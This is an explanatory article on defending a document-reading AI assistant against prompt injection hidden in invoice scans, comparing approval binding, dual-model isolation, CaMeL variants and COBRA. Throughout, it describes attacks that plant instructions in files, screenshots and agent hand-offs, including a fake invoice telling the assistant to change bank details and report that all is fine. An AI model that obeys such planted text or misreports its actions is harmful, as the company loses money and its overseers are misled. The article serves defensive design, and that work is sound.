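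However, the log then becomes a second archive of every invoice, bank account and photograph that staff have uploaded. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lists logs among the channels through which an AI agent can leak data. Encryption, strict access rules and early deletion of images reduce the risk. The invoice company might keep images for 90 days, long enough for a supplier to complain about two missed monthly payments, and keep file hashes and tool calls for longer.

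### Fewer permissions and better approvals

Each tool should have only the permissions its job requires, a principle called least privilege. At the invoice company, the lookup tool can take the supplier's number from the case the clerk has open, not from the model, so a planted instruction can't make the tool retrieve other suppliers' records. The writing tool can add an invoice marked "awaiting approval" but can't approve it, and no tool can edit bank details.

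A person can approve the remaining consequential actions, but approval becomes unreliable when there are too many requests. Willison expects users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that approvers may be tired or overloaded. Neither claim is based on measurements, but both are plausible. If the company handles 400 invoices a month and 3% fail an automatic check, an employee who reviews only the failures has 12 to check and can give each one proper attention.

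An approval should also apply to one exact action. Otherwise, a hijacked assistant could show a harmless payment for approval and then send a different one. In SecureClaw, trusted software outside the model writes the whole request ρ in a fixed form, including the action, the person asking, the inputs and the recipient. It then calculates a code with a secret key k:

h = HMAC(k, Canon(ρ))

Canon puts the request in its fixed form, and HMAC is a standard function whose output changes if any part of its input changes. The approval is valid only for the code h. A separate program, the only one that can carry out the action, first recalculates h and refuses to act if the result differs.

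Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, a text-based benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. SecureClaw's protection came both from approvals and from giving the model short summaries and reference numbers in place of raw private data. SecureClaw can't determine whether an approved action is sensible, so a loose policy can still allow a payment to the wrong recipient.

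### Separating the model that reads from the tools

Willison proposed a stricter design, the dual-model pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model processes that content and has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answer under a label such as $VAR1 and passes only the label to the privileged model. The program may pass on the answer itself only if software can verify it, for example by checking it against a fixed list of categories.

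Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a simple version to an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks whether each file is an invoice and can answer only yes or no. At most, a hostile file is wrongly included in the email, which could also happen with a fake invoice.

The pattern prevents untrusted content from choosing the action, but not from supplying a false value. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) recounts the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can plant an instruction in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan correctly and sends the document to the attacker. An account number read from an invoice poses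 the same danger.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL tags every value with its source and who may read it. Anything calculated from an untrusted value also counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

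Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL to check some policies before the program runs at all. One of their examples covers payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means the rule must hold at every point on every path the program could take. The rest means that if the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. The invoice company couldn't use this rule unchanged, because the amount always comes from an invoice and the rule would block every payment. Instead, the company could require the recipient's account to come from its own records, and the amount to match a purchase order or have a person's approval. Writing and maintaining such policies is one of CaMeL's main burdens.

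CaMeL seems to reduce usefulness only slightly when the models are capable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used five language models to test an extension of CaMeL for groups of agents. They found that it reduced usefulness modestly for the strongest models and tended to reduce it more for weaker ones.

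They also found that agents that are each protected can still be insecure when they work together. In one test, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But one of them included the text in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel. If the invoice assistant hands a summary to another agent that writes emails, it needs such a channel.

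### Tests with screenshots

The closest tests of these designs with images involve agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model wrote a complete plan, with branches for what might appear on the screen, before a quarantined VLM saw anything, so a planted instruction could not add an action to the plan.

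The protected system reportedly kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts per task. Of the 109 tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 62 within five attempts and only 31 on the first. An office assistant usually gets one attempt, so the first-attempt result is more realistic.

An attacker could still influence which branch the system took. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led it to another website, and calculated pixel changes made the VLM return the wrong place to click, even when a second model checked the answer. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report that their attacks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 cases against the protected design, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent, so separating the two models gave almost no protection against attacks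 that changed only values or branches.

The COBRA system attaches limits to each branch of the plan, such as which websites it may contact and what values it may send. Software then checks the outgoing request, because the effect of a click can't be determined from the click alone. With GPT-5 as the planner and a 7-billion-parameter open-weight VLM running locally, none of 199 attack cases succeeded. COBRA blocked legitimate work in four of 138 cases without an attack.

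On a broader set of 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The small local VLM completed 23.5% alone and 36.8% with GPT-5 planning for it. Dividing the work this way could suit a company that wants to keep its images in-house, because the hosted planner needs only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools.

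COBRA's protection depends on correct limits, and it uses a model to write them. When Zingrillo and colleagues checked 30 sets of limits against their own, one allowed an operation it should have blocked. COBRA also can't reliably verify a price that appears only on the screen. In a test with 11 tasks that lacked a necessary value, such as a delivery address, it completed ten when the user supplied the value and none when the user told it to use the record on file. It stopped safely in the second case, but an invoice assistant that stopped whenever it needed a number from an outside document would be useless.

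### What the official guidance leaves out

The 2024 guidance by NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK is for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. It covers most of the network controls and recommends inspecting downloaded models in a secure area before use. To counter prompt injection, it recommends validating and sanitising all input. This is hard to do with images, which the guidance doesn't mention, because a filter can't remove a sentence from a scan as easily as it removes forbidden characters from a web form. The guidance also doesn't discuss the tools a model can call.

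vLLM's documentation covers images in detail, but only as files that the server downloads, decodes and caches. It mentions prompt injection as a risk for the tool that runs code, and doesn't discuss instructions inside pictures. A company could follow both documents closely and still have an assistant that changes a supplier's bank details because an invoice told it to.

### One hostile invoice, step by step

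Suppose the invoice company rebuilds its assistant with these controls, and a fraudster then imitates a supplier that bills €20,000 a month. The fake invoice shows a total of €20,900 and a new account number. The fraudster has also added faint text instructing the assistant to update the bank details and report that everything is in order.

The clerk opens the supplier's case and uploads the scan. The file is an ordinary JPEG, so the isolated decoder passes on its pixels, including the faint text. The clerk clicks "Check invoice". Clerks need the same few checks every time, so the company uses ordinary code instead of a privileged model. The code sends the scan to the VLM, which has no tools and can return only four fields.

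| Field | Accepted form | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A number from the supplier list | Compares it with the case the clerk opened |
| Invoice number | Up to 20 letters and digits | Rejects duplicates |
| Total | An amount with two decimals | Asks a person if it differs from the purchase order by more than 5% |
| Account number | A valid bank account number | Compares it with the payment record, which it can't change |

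Even if the planted text controls the VLM's entire answer, the VLM can't request a change of bank details, and the code discards anything outside the four fields. If the VLM returns the new account number, the comparison fails and an employee calls the supplier, using the phone number in the company's records, not the one on the invoice. If the text makes the VLM return the old number, the comparison succeeds, but any payment goes to the real supplier's account.

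The code accepts the false total because it has the correct form and is only 4.5% above the purchase order. The VLM may have read it correctly, since the fraudster printed a false amount. The fraudster gains nothing because the money goes to the real supplier, but a dishonest supplier could exploit the same tolerance to collect an extra €900 a month, or €10,800 a year. Lowering the tolerance to 1% would catch this, but staff would have more invoices to check.

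Some invoices, such as one for an emergency repair, have no purchase order. A person has to approve the total on these, and the screen should show the scan beside the VLM's figure so that the approver can spot a misreading. If the invoice is false, the VLM's figure will still match the scan, and only somebody who knows what work was done can notice the problem. A fake company that asks to become a supplier has no payment history to compare with, so staff should verify new suppliers without the assistant.

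Clerks lose the freedom to ask the assistant for anything they like. The company could give them a separate chat for questions about a scan, with no tools and no access to payment records. A sentence planted in the scan could still make the model tell a clerk that the supplier had confirmed a new account. The clerk might believe it but couldn't change the account alone, because the company requires two signatures.
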